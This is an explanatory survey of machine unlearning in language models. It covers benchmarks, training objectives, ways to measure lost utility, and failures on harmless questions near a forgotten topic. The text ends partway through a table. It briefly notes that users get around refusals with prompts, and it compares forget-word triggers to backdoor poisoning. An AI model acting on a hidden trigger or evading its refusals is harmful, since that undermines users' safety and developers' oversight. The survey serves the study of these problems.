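# Machine unlearning in language models and its cost to performance on ordinary questions

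## What unlearning asks of a model and why other answers change

Machine unlearning changes a trained language model so that it no longer gives out chosen content, such as a novel, a private person's medical history or a protocol for reconstructing a virus. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts, and no single weight stands for the novel or the person. Unlearning is usually a short extra round of training that shifts many weights at once, which tends to change answers about other things too. The *forget set* contains examples that represent the content to remove, and the *retain set* contains examples of what the model should go on doing. *Utility* is how well the model answers questions outside the removed content.

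### What people want removed, and why developers do not retrain

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites copyright lawsuits against OpenAI and GitHub as reasons a developer might have to remove protected text from a model. A developer might also have to remove personal data, since the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to erasure. In an example from *MUSE*, the developer has 30 days to meet each deletion request, and a second request arrives 31 days after the first. The second round of unlearning therefore has to start from a model that the first round has already altered.

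Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find prompts that get around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that a model without hazardous knowledge stays safer even when such a prompt works. They want to remove specialist material, such as methods for reconstructing viruses, and keep general biology. That line is hard to draw because the same information often has beneficial uses, as Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Li and colleagues accept that unlearning reduces what a model can do, and suggest serving the unaltered model to approved researchers.

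Deleting the offending documents and retraining a large model from scratch costs too much to repeat for every request. The documents can also be hard to find. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) note in *RWKU* that one remembered fact may come from many places in the training data, and that outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most open models.

### Three goals under one name

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers use "unlearning" for several different aims. Three of them matter most here.

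The strictest aim of unlearning is to match a *retrained reference model*, which is a model trained the same way but without the forget set. Formally, unlearning succeeds if the altered model lies within a chosen tolerance τ of the retrained one, under a chosen measure of distance between their weights or behaviour. A weaker aim is for the model to stop producing the content, whatever it produces instead. The last aim is for the model to refuse openly, by answering "I don't know" or saying that it cannot help.

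These goals can conflict. A model that never saw a certain novel guesses at questions about it instead of refusing them, and some of its guesses are partly right. A model that refuses every such question therefore meets the third goal but moves away from the first, which is to behave like a model that never saw the text. Yoon and colleagues describe a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics. It could decline every question in that collection and still have the general skill the collection taught it. Under the strict definition, it may keep that skill only if a model retrained without the collection would also have it.

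The right goal depends on the content to be unlearned. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue that stopping the model from outputting the content is enough to prevent verbatim copying under ordinary conditions, but that hazardous knowledge needs to be removed from the model itself. They found no method that produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the content.

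The goal of unlearning also determines what counts as damage. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compare each prediction with the retrained model's, so an answer that retraining would also have lost does not count as a side effect. A developer who only wants to stop certain output will more naturally compare predictions with the original model's.

Four benchmarks, each a standard set of content and test questions, recur throughout the field:

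- **TOFU**, from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, contains 200 invented authors with 20 question–answer pairs each, of whom the model must forget 2, 10 or 20.
- **MUSE** uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, with six criteria that range from verbatim copying to repeated requests.
- **WMDP** has in its current version 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security.
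- **RWKU** names 200 famous people as targets and supplies no text for either forgetting or retaining.

Researchers using TOFU or MUSE first train the content into the model, as *PreUnlearn* (2026) points out, whereas WMDP and RWKU target knowledge already in the model. With TOFU and MUSE, it therefore takes little compute to produce a reference model retrained without the content. WMDP and RWKU are closer to real deployment but offer no such reference, so a good score on either is evidence of suppression, not of equivalence with retraining.

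### The common objective

Most methods that retrain the weights minimise some version of one quantity:

**total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss**

A loss is a number that training lowers. In ordinary language-model training, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next piece of text, averaged over the text. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning*, Xu, Du and colleagues give a general formulation in which the forget loss is this ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so lowering the total loss raises the error on the forget set, a method called gradient ascent. Other methods use a different forget loss, such as the ordinary loss on a refusal or, in RMU, a term that drives the model's internal states towards a random direction.

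The second part is the *retain term*, which penalises change on the retain set and is weighted by a number λ. If λ is 0, nothing in the objective penalises damage elsewhere, and if it is very large, the model barely changes and keeps the content it was meant to forget. No value is right in general, and the effect of a fixed value changes during training. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens when the retain term compares the model with its original version. The two are identical at the start, so the retain term has almost no effect and the forget loss dominates. Later, the forget loss has shrunk and the retain term dominates.

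Retain terms come in two common forms, and Maini and colleagues tried both. One trains the model on the correct answers to retain questions, and the other trains it to match the original model's predictions.

### Logits, KL divergence and distillation

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

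In a simplified example with invented figures, a model is asked "In what year was Julius Caesar assassinated?" and its vocabulary has only three tokens: "44", "In" (as in "In 44 BC") and "I" (the start of "I don't know").

| First token | Original logit | Original probability | Logit after unlearning | Probability after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "44" | 4 | 0.867 | 4 | 0.665 |
| "In" | 2 | 0.117 | 2 | 0.090 |
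| "I" | 0 | 0.016 | 3 | 0.245 |

Unlearning a different topic has raised the logit of the token that begins a refusal. This changes all three probabilities, because they must add up to one. The most likely token is still "44", so a test that records only the top answer doesn't detect the change, even though the model now begins a refusal about a quarter of the time.

*KL divergence* registers the change. For distributions P and Q it is the sum, over all tokens, of P × ln(P/Q). With the original model as P and the altered one as Q:

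0.867 × ln(0.867/0.665) + 0.117 × ln(0.117/0.090) + 0.016 × ln(0.016/0.245) ≈ 0.22

Identical distributions give zero. The result also depends on the order of the distributions, because the first one, P, supplies the weights in the sum. The new refusal has a weight of 0.016 when the original model is P and 0.245 when the altered model is P. With the altered model as P, the result is about 0.47. Maini and colleagues put the original model first in their retain term.

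*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, to reproduce the probabilities of another, the *teacher*. Here the original model is the teacher, the altered model is the student, and the loss is the KL divergence from the first calculation. The slope of that loss with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which gives −0.20 for "44", −0.03 for "In" and +0.23 for "I". Training moves against the slope, so it raises the first two logits and lowers the third. If the target is instead the bare answer "44", with probability 1, the slopes become −0.33, +0.09 and +0.24, and training also lowers the logit for "In", although "In 44 BC" was a good way to begin. Training on the teacher's full distribution therefore preserves behaviour that training on a single correct answer can suppress.

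In one comparison by Peleg and colleagues, methods that matched the original model's output distribution on the retain set harmed performance on other questions less than methods that trained on the set's answers. The methods also used different forget losses, so the retain term may not explain the whole difference.

The teacher need not be the original model. For image classifiers, Dolgova and Stich trained a small teacher only on retained pictures that resembled the forgotten ones. They then used its probabilities as targets for the forgotten pictures, to approximate what a retrained model would have predicted for them. With language models, the teacher can also be a copy of the model that is instructed to withhold the information to be forgotten.

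### Why the change spreads

Unlearning changes other answers mainly because the same weights are used for many facts and skills. Dolgova and Stich analyze this effect in linear regression, where a prediction is the inner product of a weight vector and the example's features. Gradient ascent on a single forget example moves the weights along that example's feature vector, which shifts the prediction for any other example in proportion to the overlap between the two feature vectors. The extra squared error relative to a retrained model grows, to leading order, with the square of the overlap.

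A similar pattern appears in language models, although they are not linear. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how close retained examples were to the forget set in the model's internal representations. For closer examples, the model's answers before and after unlearning had less word overlap, as measured by ROUGE-L.

Closeness might still be a proxy for some other property of those examples. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested the cause more directly by varying the model while holding the data and methods fixed. They trained six small models on English Wikipedia, varying the share of training steps, from none to all, in which biology articles could update only a small reserved group of weights. The larger the share, the more separate biology became from everything else inside the model. They then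 unlearned biology from all six. At the same level of forgetting, the most separated models suffered about four times less damage on other topics under two methods, and 1.3 times less under the third, with overlapping margins of error. The special training may have changed other properties too, and these models have only 254 million weights, but this is the best evidence so far that shared structure is a cause of the damage and not just correlated with it.

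Peleg and colleagues unlearned 25 facts about the 1986 *Challenger* disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The table shows answers to three kinds of question before and after unlearning with NPO, a bounded alternative to gradient ascent, or with gradient difference, which is gradient ascent plus training on retain answers. Each score is a percentage for the example's whole category.

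| Kind of question | Example | Original | NPO | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart? | 92 | 16 | 0 |
| Near neighbour | In what year did Space Shuttle Challenger perform its first flight? | 44 | 16 | 0 |
| Unrelated | In what year was Julius Caesar assassinated? | 86 | 85 | 64 |

Gradient difference removed the model's knowledge of the shuttle's first flight along with the target knowledge, even though that flight had nothing to do with the disaster. NPO did not affect what the model knew about Caesar, but it still removed most of what the model knew about the shuttle.

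Unlearning can change other answers partly because the forget set consists largely of ordinary language. A sentence about the Challenger shuttle breaking apart contains a name, a unit of time and English grammar, and a loss that penalises the sentence can penalise all of these. Peleg and colleagues asked their models which letter is the first to occur a second time in "Challenger". The original model answered correctly (L), but five of six altered models gave a wrong answer or gibberish. The word had appeared only in forget examples during unlearning, so the models saw no examples that separated the name from the accident.

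The retain set is meant to prevent this. By definition it is all the training data outside the forget set, but *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) notes that storage, privacy and access constraints usually make using all of it impractical. Researchers instead use a sample of text close to the target and some general text. Even the complete set might not be enough. Dolgova and Stich show that, in an idealised classifier, further training on all the retained data can exactly restore the classifier's answers on that data while new inputs that share features with the forget set remain wrong.

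A better sample can help a great deal. Peleg and colleagues added retain questions about the shuttle, about other uses of the word and about unrelated things phrased the same way, and also widened the range of forget questions. The average retain score under gradient difference rose from 24 to 45 per cent, compared with 51 for the original model. Under NPO it did not improve (41 before, 40 after). The model trained with NPO on the narrower set scored 77 per cent on the retain questions used in training, compared with 28 for the original model, but 21 on new questions about the same topics, compared with 36 for the original.

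## Measuring the loss on ordinary questions

A fair test of utility uses questions that played no part in unlearning, because a model can do well on the retain questions it trained on and badly on new ones, as Peleg and colleagues' NPO model did. The developer asks the model these questions immediately before and after unlearning, with the same prompts and text-generation settings.

The baseline for TOFU and MUSE needs to be chosen with care, because both first train the model on the content it will later unlearn. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found that this training already causes a substantial drop on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Comparing the unlearned model with the untouched one would count that drop as an effect of unlearning.

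### What to test, in order

General knowledge is easy to test, and most papers report it. The usual test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects with four options each. The scoring program often compares the logits of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest, without having the model write an answer. A model that would refuse a question in conversation can still get full marks for it, because the comparison leaves out the logit of the token that begins the refusal.

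Broken text can go unnoticed in the same way. Fan and colleagues asked an NPO model and an RMU model a WMDP question about the risks of obtaining virus particles. Both chose D, while the original model had correctly chosen B. NPO had pushed the logits of all four letters down to similarly low values, so the NPO model's choice of D meant little. When the models had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated "@nate" and the RMU model wrote a nonsensical sentence.

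The order of the answer options also affects scores. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in one multiple-choice test of forgetting, moving the correct answers to position D raised the score of gradient difference from 76.0 to 100. The altered model tended to pick A regardless of the question. This bias can also raise or lower a utility score, so the test is worth rerunning with the options shuffled.

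Unlearning can damage a model's free-form answers while barely changing its MMLU score, or lower its MMLU score much more than the quality of its free-form answers, so neither test can replace the other. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) unlearned Harry Potter from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by several methods, then tested each resulting model on MMLU and on 100 general questions requiring free-form answers. With NPO and a KL retain term, MMLU fell by less than a point (61.46 to 60.55), but word overlap with the reference answers fell from 84.29 to 26.38. With gradient ascent on question–answer pairs, word overlap fell only to 75.80, but MMLU fell to 36.45.

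Word overlap is a rough measure. TOFU uses ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. One reference answer reads "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that wrongly replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance" matches eight of the ten words and scores 0.8, while the correct reply "Historical Fiction" scores 0.2. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, warn about this effect in TOFU, where answers are long and follow templates. MUSE also measures utility by word overlap, on questions about its retain set, but its answers are often a single word. RWKU covers a wider range of general abilities, including reasoning, factuality and fluency, according to Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) in *Learning What to Forget*.

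A second model can instead judge whether an answer implies the reference answer. Fan and colleagues compared three such judges on questions about hazardous biology. The three judges produced largely similar comparisons of the unlearning methods, but the original model's score ranged from 0.62 to 0.72 depending on the judge. A developer who uses one judge before unlearning and another afterward could therefore record a ten-point loss even if the model's performance hadn't changed.

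Fan and colleagues tested reasoning with GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and instruction following with IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. NPO and similar methods lost much more on these two tests than on multiple-choice tests. By contrast, DPO (direct preference optimisation), which here trains the model to prefer a refusal to the forgotten answer, looked no better than the NPO family on MMLU, but its GSM8K and IFEval scores stayed close to the original model's. Both tests count a refusal, a change of format and a real failure of reasoning as the same error, so someone has to read a sample of the failures to tell them apart.

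Fluency needs a separate test, especially on questions about the target, where the developer does not want a correct answer and accuracy does not measure quality. Maini and colleagues saw models start to produce gibberish after two passes through the forget set. One answer about an invented author's career ended in "running running running". Dorna and colleagues use a classifier to estimate whether a reply is gibberish. It will accept a fluent false answer, and presumably a polite refusal too. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) checks fluency and coherence on ordinary prompts with AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended writing.

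The last measure is the refusal rate on harmless prompts. Searching replies for stock phrases is quick but misses refusals that are worded differently, and Maini and colleagues collected about 100 ways to say "I don't know". It also helps to count refusals separately for questions the original model answered correctly and those it got wrong, since refusing the latter may be an improvement. The prompts should include harmless questions close to the unlearning target, because over-refusal can be common on those even when the refusal rate on general prompts is low.

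These tests should be run on the version of the model that users will get. Companies often store weights at lower precision to save memory, and Fan and colleagues found that this can change the results a great deal. On the books part of MUSE, RMU's retain score was 59.55 at full precision, 55.80 with 8-bit weights and 25.84 with 4-bit weights. NPO's fell only from 55.31 to 48.79.

### TOFU's Model Utility and Forget Quality

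Many papers report only two numbers, both from TOFU. Model Utility combines nine sub-scores. Maini and colleagues take questions from three sets at increasing distance from the forget set: other invented authors, real authors and facts about the world. On each set they compute three scores between 0 and 1:

- the probability the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for length on the invented authors and taken relative to a list of options on the other two sets;
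- ROUGE-L recall;
- 1 − R, or zero if that is negative, where the *truth ratio* R is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased correct one.

Model Utility is the harmonic mean of the nine sub-scores, which is 9 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so one very low score lowers it sharply. Suppose eight sub-scores are 0.65 and one is 0.05. The ordinary average is (8 × 0.65 + 0.05) / 9 ≈ 0.58, but the harmonic mean is 9 / (8/0.65 + 1/0.05) ≈ 0.28. Raising the eight good scores to 0.75 would increase the harmonic mean only to 0.29, whereas raising the bad one to 0.10 would increase it to 0.40.

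The harmonic mean can show that performance has dropped but not where, since nine equal scores of 0.28 would produce the same figure. When Maini and colleagues unlearned 5 per cent of the invented authors with gradient difference, word overlap fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts. None of the nine sub-scores covers mathematics or instruction following.

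Papers also use different formulas for Model Utility. *KUDA* (2026) uses a later version with six metrics per set instead of three, and Dorna and colleagues evaluate on paraphrased questions and divide by the model's score before unlearning. A Model Utility of 0.6 in one paper may therefore not be comparable to 0.6 in another.

Forget Quality asks whether the unlearned model behaves like the retrained reference model on the forget set. Maini and colleagues compute R for every forget question under both models, which gives two lists of numbers. For any value x, each list has some share of entries at or below x. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is the largest difference between those two shares, over all x. Forget Quality is the p-value of D: the probability of a gap at least this large if both lists came from the same distribution. With n forget questions, *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives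 the approximation

p ≈ 2 × exp(−n × D²)

A small p-value is good evidence that the two models respond differently to the forget questions, but it does not measure the size of the difference, because p depends on the number of questions, n, as well as on the gap, D. TOFU's three forget sets have 40, 200 and 400 questions. A gap of 0.15 gives p ≈ 0.81 with 40 questions, 0.02 with 200 and 0.0002 with 400. The p-value also does not show the direction of the difference. The unlearned model may still retain the answers, or it may assign them a lower probability than a model that never saw them. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports runs in which Forget Quality rose to its maximum and then fell as unlearning went too far.

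A large p-value is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats anything above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. By the formula, a gap of up to about 0.30 passes that threshold with 40 questions, but only about 0.10 with 400. Maini and colleagues also note that a model producing gibberish may give similar, tiny probabilities to right and wrong answers and so match the retrained model's truth ratios. They rely on Model Utility to detect such models, which is a good reason never to quote Forget Quality alone. *SOUL* (2024) uses "Forget Quality" to mean 1 − p in a comparison of the forget set with the retain set, so a high score there means that the two distributions differ.

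### How a summed score misleads

Zhong and colleagues summarise each method by adding up its improvements and subtracting its losses. The calculation for gradient ascent on question–answer pairs about Harry Potter is as follows.

| Measure | Original | After unlearning | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, 100 forget questions | 32.13 | 0.00 | +32.13 |
| Word overlap, 500 forget questions | 39.99 | 0.00 | +39.99 |
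| Word overlap, 100 retain questions | 84.29 | 75.80 | −8.49 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61.46 | 36.45 | −25.01 |
| **Sum** | | | **+38.62** |

That total is the third best of the 12 altered models in the comparison, even though the model has lost most of its general knowledge. Random guessing scores 25 on MMLU, so the original model scored about 36 points above chance and the altered model about 11.

The total is high partly because it counts forgetting twice. The 500 questions are an expansion of the original 100, so the two scores measure much the same thing. The sum is −1.37 with only the 100-question score and +6.49 with only the 500-question score. Zhong and colleagues' own method, which distils a prompted teacher, ranks first under all three versions (+55.90, +21.89 and +28.04), so the double counting does not affect their main result, but it does matter when using the column to choose among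 the other methods.

A harmonic mean would have penalized the collapse more, but the result would still depend on which measures it included. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods on TOFU by the harmonic mean of forgetting, utility and privacy. They measured privacy by how closely a model matched the retrained reference model on tests that try to detect training data. Gradient difference came last with a score of 0.009, but first with 0.87 when they left privacy out. It pushed forgetting so far that the model no longer resembled a retrained one, so its rank depends on whether that resemblance is the goal.

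### How many questions are enough

Zhong and colleagues' retain test has 100 questions. If every answer were either right or wrong and the true accuracy were 84 per cent, the standard error would be √(0.84 × 0.16 / 100) ≈ 0.037, and a 95 per cent interval would extend about 7 points either way. Word-overlap scores with the same average vary at most this much, and usually less, so 7 points is an upper limit on their margin of error. The retain score for Zhong and colleagues' own method fell by about 6 points, from 84.29 to 78.33. Without the scores on individual questions, it is hard to say how much of that fall is due to chance.

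Asking both models the same questions helps, because only the questions whose result changes contribute to the measured loss. Suppose unlearning turns 6 per cent of answers from right to wrong and 4 per cent from wrong to right, for a net loss of 2 points. The standard error of that loss is √((0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02²) / n), which is 3.2 points with 100 questions, so a test of that size cannot reliably detect a two-point loss.

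If the model answers the same questions before and after unlearning, a test of about 1,000 questions has a 95 per cent margin of error of 2 points, but a true loss of 2 points would be significant only about half the time. Detecting that loss four times in five takes about 2,000 questions. With different questions before and after, it would take roughly 6,500 for each model at an accuracy near 80 per cent. The same-question figures depend on how many answers switch between right and wrong, so a method that switches many answers for a small net loss needs a larger test. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, which is plenty for the overall score, but many of its subjects have only about 100.

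Fan and colleagues estimate this kind of error for their forgetting scores by drawing 1,000 random resamples of the test questions. This accounts for the choice of questions but not the randomness of training, since repeating the unlearning with a different random seed produces a different model. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) argues for repeated runs. Three runs are few, but they at least show whether two methods differ by more than two runs of the same method do.

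### Comparing methods at the same strength

A method that causes little forgetting will also do little damage, so comparing utility means little unless the methods have produced equal forgetting. The direct solution is to adjust each method until it reaches the same level of forgetting, then compare the utility scores. Wybitul and colleagues found the fourfold difference in collateral damage through this kind of comparison.

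Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, do it the other way round, matching utility and then comparing forgetting. They found that tuning each method's settings was too erratic and expensive for this. Instead they mix the weights from before and after unlearning:

mixed weights = (1 − α) × original + α × unlearned

Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the unlearned one. The procedure uses the largest α that keeps a set share of the original model's score on retain questions. *GRU* (2025) applies the same procedure with the share set at 85, 90 and 95 per cent.

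Mixing changes the results greatly. Wang and colleagues measure memory by *extraction strength*, which is high if the model needs only a short piece of the answer to complete the rest exactly. Before mixing, plain gradient ascent scored near zero on both the forget and retain questions. After mixing, when Llama-2-7B had to forget 5 per cent of TOFU's authors, its forget score was 0.70, close to the original model's 0.77, so nearly all of its apparent success had come from destroying the model. In the same test, also after mixing, NPO scored 0.11 and gradient ascent with a KL retain term scored 0.10.

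The retain scores did not match exactly, at 0.78 for gradient ascent and 0.72 for the other two methods. The ranking also depends on the task. When the task was to forget 1 per cent of authors, gradient ascent did better than NPO (0.13 against 0.25). To measure the loss on ordinary questions, a developer can use the same mixing in reverse, choosing α for each method so that the forget scores agree and then running the utility tests on the mixed models.

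A comparison at a single matched point can still favour one method by luck. To avoid this, the developer runs each method at several settings, usually of the retain weight λ, and plots utility against forgetting. One method is clearly better if its curve lies above the other's throughout. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much forgetting the task requires. When Fan and colleagues drew these curves on WMDP, RMU gave the better trade-off as long as utility had to stay at a reasonable level. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no copy of the original model, removed more of the targeted knowledge but also reduced utility more.

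The plot should also include points from successive stages of one run. Maini and colleagues found that with gradient difference, the model first lost a great deal of utility and then regained some while forgetting got worse, so the last checkpoint of such a run is an arbitrary place to stop.

### Which forgetting score to match on

Matching models by their forgetting scores is only as reliable as the scores themselves. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes models that scored close to zero on TOFU's forgetting metrics but still revealed the sensitive content in other words. Two models with equal scores may therefore have forgotten very different amounts.

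Dorna and colleagues tested 12 forgetting metrics on 60 small models, half of which had learned the target facts. They measured how often each metric ranked a model with the knowledge above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. ROUGE scored 0.79, extraction strength 0.92 and the truth ratio 0.95. They then checked whether each metric's results held after they compressed the unlearned models or briefly retrained them on the forget set. The truth ratio did poorly under retraining, and extraction strength did best overall. Wang and colleagues had reached the same conclusion with different tests, so extraction strength is a sensible default for matching. However, both groups relied on TOFU, and Dorna and colleagues did not test the utility metrics in a comparable way.

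Attacking the model to see what it still knows can also give misleading results. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that some tests give the model so much new information that they may reteach it the content, and that others depend on spurious correlations. They conclude that current tests can overstate or understate success. They ask evaluators to add as little information as possible and to take the eventual task into account.

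Dorna and colleagues advise tuning with only the scores a developer would have in practice, those for forgetting the known target and for general utility. This rules out Forget Quality, which requires a retrained reference model that most developers don't have.

### A minimum report

Someone who has to judge an unlearned model needs at least the following:

- the goal (matching a retrained model, stopping certain output or refusing), the exact starting model and the numerical precision of the version that users will get;
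- separate scores before and after for MMLU, free-form answers, reasoning, instruction following, fluency and refusals of harmless prompts, including prompts close to the target;
- for each test, the number of questions, how many answers changed in each direction and a 95 per cent interval for the change;
- results from at least three unlearning runs with different seeds;
- a forgetting score on reworded questions, and utility either at a stated level of forgetting or along the whole curve;
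- on TOFU, all nine sub-scores behind Model Utility, and D and n next to the p-value;
- a random sample of unedited answers to forget questions and to ordinary ones.

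## Harmless questions close to the forgotten topic

After unlearning, a model can do well on general tests and still fail harmless questions that mention the removed topic. These failures barely change the overall score because few test questions come near any one topic. Suppose 2 per cent of a test's questions are close to the removed topic, and unlearning cuts accuracy on them from 60 per cent to 25, the level expected from guessing. The overall score then falls by only 0.02 × 35 = 0.7 points. If the removed topic is part of biology, though, someone who uses the model to study biology might ask such questions every day.

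Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, call the ability at risk *forget-adjacent utility*. To measure it, take a harmless question x with correct answer y, and a change T that brings in some context c from the removed topic but leaves the question and its answer as they were. Then

**forget-adjacent utility = average score on T(x; c), marked against y**

where the average runs over questions, contexts and kinds of change. The harmless answer must neither contain the removed knowledge nor help anyone infer it, so a model has no good reason to withhold it.

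### Three tests near the boundary

Ling and colleagues built three tests from MMLU questions, for models that had unlearned the biosecurity and cybersecurity material behind WMDP.

- **Perturbed MMLU** replaces one wrong option with a term from the forget set. In a question about what a keloid is, option D becomes "SARS-CoV-2", and the right answer is still "a firm mass of scar tissue".
- **WMDP→MMLU** puts a whole WMDP question, with its answer, in front of an MMLU question. In one example, a question about telling natural epidemics from deliberate attacks comes before a problem in abstract algebra, and only the algebra counts.
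- **Bio-MNCP** puts a one-line label above the question and comes in two versions. The same accounting question appears once under "Context label: general biology" and once under "Context label: biosecurity risk".

The table gives the percentage of questions that Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, answered correctly before and after unlearning. RMU-LAT adds adversarial training to RMU, and RA² is Ling and colleagues' own method. The last column is for the "biosecurity risk" label.

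| Model | MMLU | Perturbed MMLU | WMDP→MMLU | Bio-MNCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| RMU | 56.4 | 51.5 | 29.4 | 50.0 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.5 | 24.6 | 42.2 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 55.7 | 43.0 | 56.2 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Ling and colleagues first compare each score with the same model's MMLU score, which gives RMU losses of 4.9 points on perturbed MMLU, 27.0 with a hazardous question in front, and 6.4 on Bio-MNCP. But extra text can distract any model, so the unmodified model's score on the same test is a better baseline. The unmodified model scores 3 points higher on perturbed MMLU than on plain MMLU, presumably because a virus is easy to rule out as an answer to a question about scars. RMU's loss there is therefore 9.6 points, about twice the original 4.9. A hazardous question in front lowers the unmodified model's score by only 2.2 points,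 and RMU scores 26.5 points below it, close to guessing. On Bio-MNCP, the new baseline reduces RMU's loss to 3.1 points.

The Bio-MNCP accuracies are weak evidence because the test appears to be small. The single-run scores are consistent with 64 questions (56.25 per cent is 36 out of 64). If that is the size, RMU got two fewer right than the unmodified model and RA² got two more. Averages over ten training runs were similar, at 50.2 per cent for RMU and 56.7 per cent for RA², but repeating the training doesn't add questions to the test.

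Ling and colleagues also use Bio-MNCP to compute a finer measure, the *cue gap*. For each prompt, they take each model's logits for the letters A to D, subtract their mean, and compute the distance between the altered model's four values and the original's. The cue gap is that distance under the biosecurity label minus the distance under the harmless one. It averaged 1.44 for RMU, 2.54 for RMU-LAT and 0.60 for RA². Gradient ascent had a gap of only 0.07 because it had badly damaged the model under both labels, so the cue gap is informative only alongside accuracy.

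### Forget words as triggers

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, compare this failure to a backdoor attack, in which someone poisons the training data so that a chosen word makes the model misbehave. Unlearning can do much the same by accident. RMU trains the model to produce a random internal state on forget text and its usual states on retain text. When a term such as "SARS-CoV-2" is frequent in the forget text and rare in the retain text, the model learns to associate it with the random state, and produces that state even when the term appears in a harmless question.

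If this is right, a stronger push towards the random state should make the model more fragile. Dang and colleagues found that accuracy on perturbed MMLU did tend to fall as they increased the push. Peleg and colleagues' finding also fits this explanation. After they unlearned the *Challenger* disaster with RMU, the model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but did not react to "challenger" in lower case. If the model had lost its knowledge of the event, capitalisation would probably have made little difference.

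Other methods can be more fragile than RMU. In Dang and colleagues' tests, the unmodified Zephyr-7B scored 59.8 on perturbed MMLU. RMU scored 47.3, NPO with a KL retain term 29.4, and DPO with a squared-error retain term 24.9, which is no better than guessing. Plain MMLU scores were a poor guide to this fragility, since they fell only from 58.4 to 56.8 for RMU, 55.8 for NPO and 53.5 for DPO.

The proposed remedy, random noise augmentation (RNA), changes only the retain term. Before comparing the altered model with the original on retain text, it adds a little random noise to the original's internal state at one layer, to make the altered model less sensitive to small shifts like those a forget word causes. The perturbed score rose from 24.9 to 56.0 for the DPO variant, from 29.4 to 48.0 for NPO with KL, and from 47.3 to 52.3 for RMU, while plain MMLU barely moved. WMDP accuracy also rose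 by 0.5 to 3.3 points for all nine methods tested, so RNA seems to weaken forgetting slightly. Models trained with RNA also relearned the removed knowledge faster from a few forget examples.

Dang and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee as well, but it promises less than the word suggests. They estimate the probability that the noise cancels the effect of a forget word as

½ − (1/π) × arctan[√(η/ν) / (1 + r)]

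where η is the variance of the disturbance the word causes, ν is the variance of the added noise, and r says how much more sensitive the model's loss is with the word present than without it. If η = ν and r = 1, this comes to about 0.35, and it can never exceed one half. The measured improvements are the better reason to use the method.

### How RA² redirects forgotten text

RMU moves forget text to a region of the model's internal space that ordinary text doesn't occupy, so the later layers receive states they never learned to process. RA² (retain-anchored attraction), which Ling and colleagues apply to Zephyr-7B, instead moves forget text to a region that ordinary text does occupy.

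1. Run ordinary Wikipedia text through the model and collect the internal state of each token at layer 7. Pick 5,000 of these states, as widely spread as possible, to serve as *anchors*. Keep updating them as training goes on.
2. For each token of forget text, find the three anchors closest in direction to its state.
3. Train the model to turn the token's state towards those anchors. The loss is the sum of αⱼ × (1 − cos(u, rⱼ)), where u is the token's state, rⱼ is an anchor, and the weight αⱼ is larger for closer anchors. At distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the weights are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28.
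4. At layer 8, penalise any change in the model's states on retain text.

The anchors exist only during training, so the finished model is no slower to run.

In one example, Ling and colleagues asked the RMU model and the RA² model "What pigment gives plants their green color?", and both answered chlorophyll. They then added a note before the question saying that the prompt came from a biosecurity risk review and that nobody needed operational instructions. With the note, the RMU model wrote "This is a saaaa", while the RA² model still answered chlorophyll.

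The best evidence for the mechanism comes from an experiment that changed only the direction and strength of the push. The WMDP score here is the average of the biosecurity and cybersecurity scores, and a lower score means more forgetting.

| Push on forget text | WMDP | MMLU | Perturbed MMLU | WMDP→MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 58.9 | 61.1 | 55.8 |
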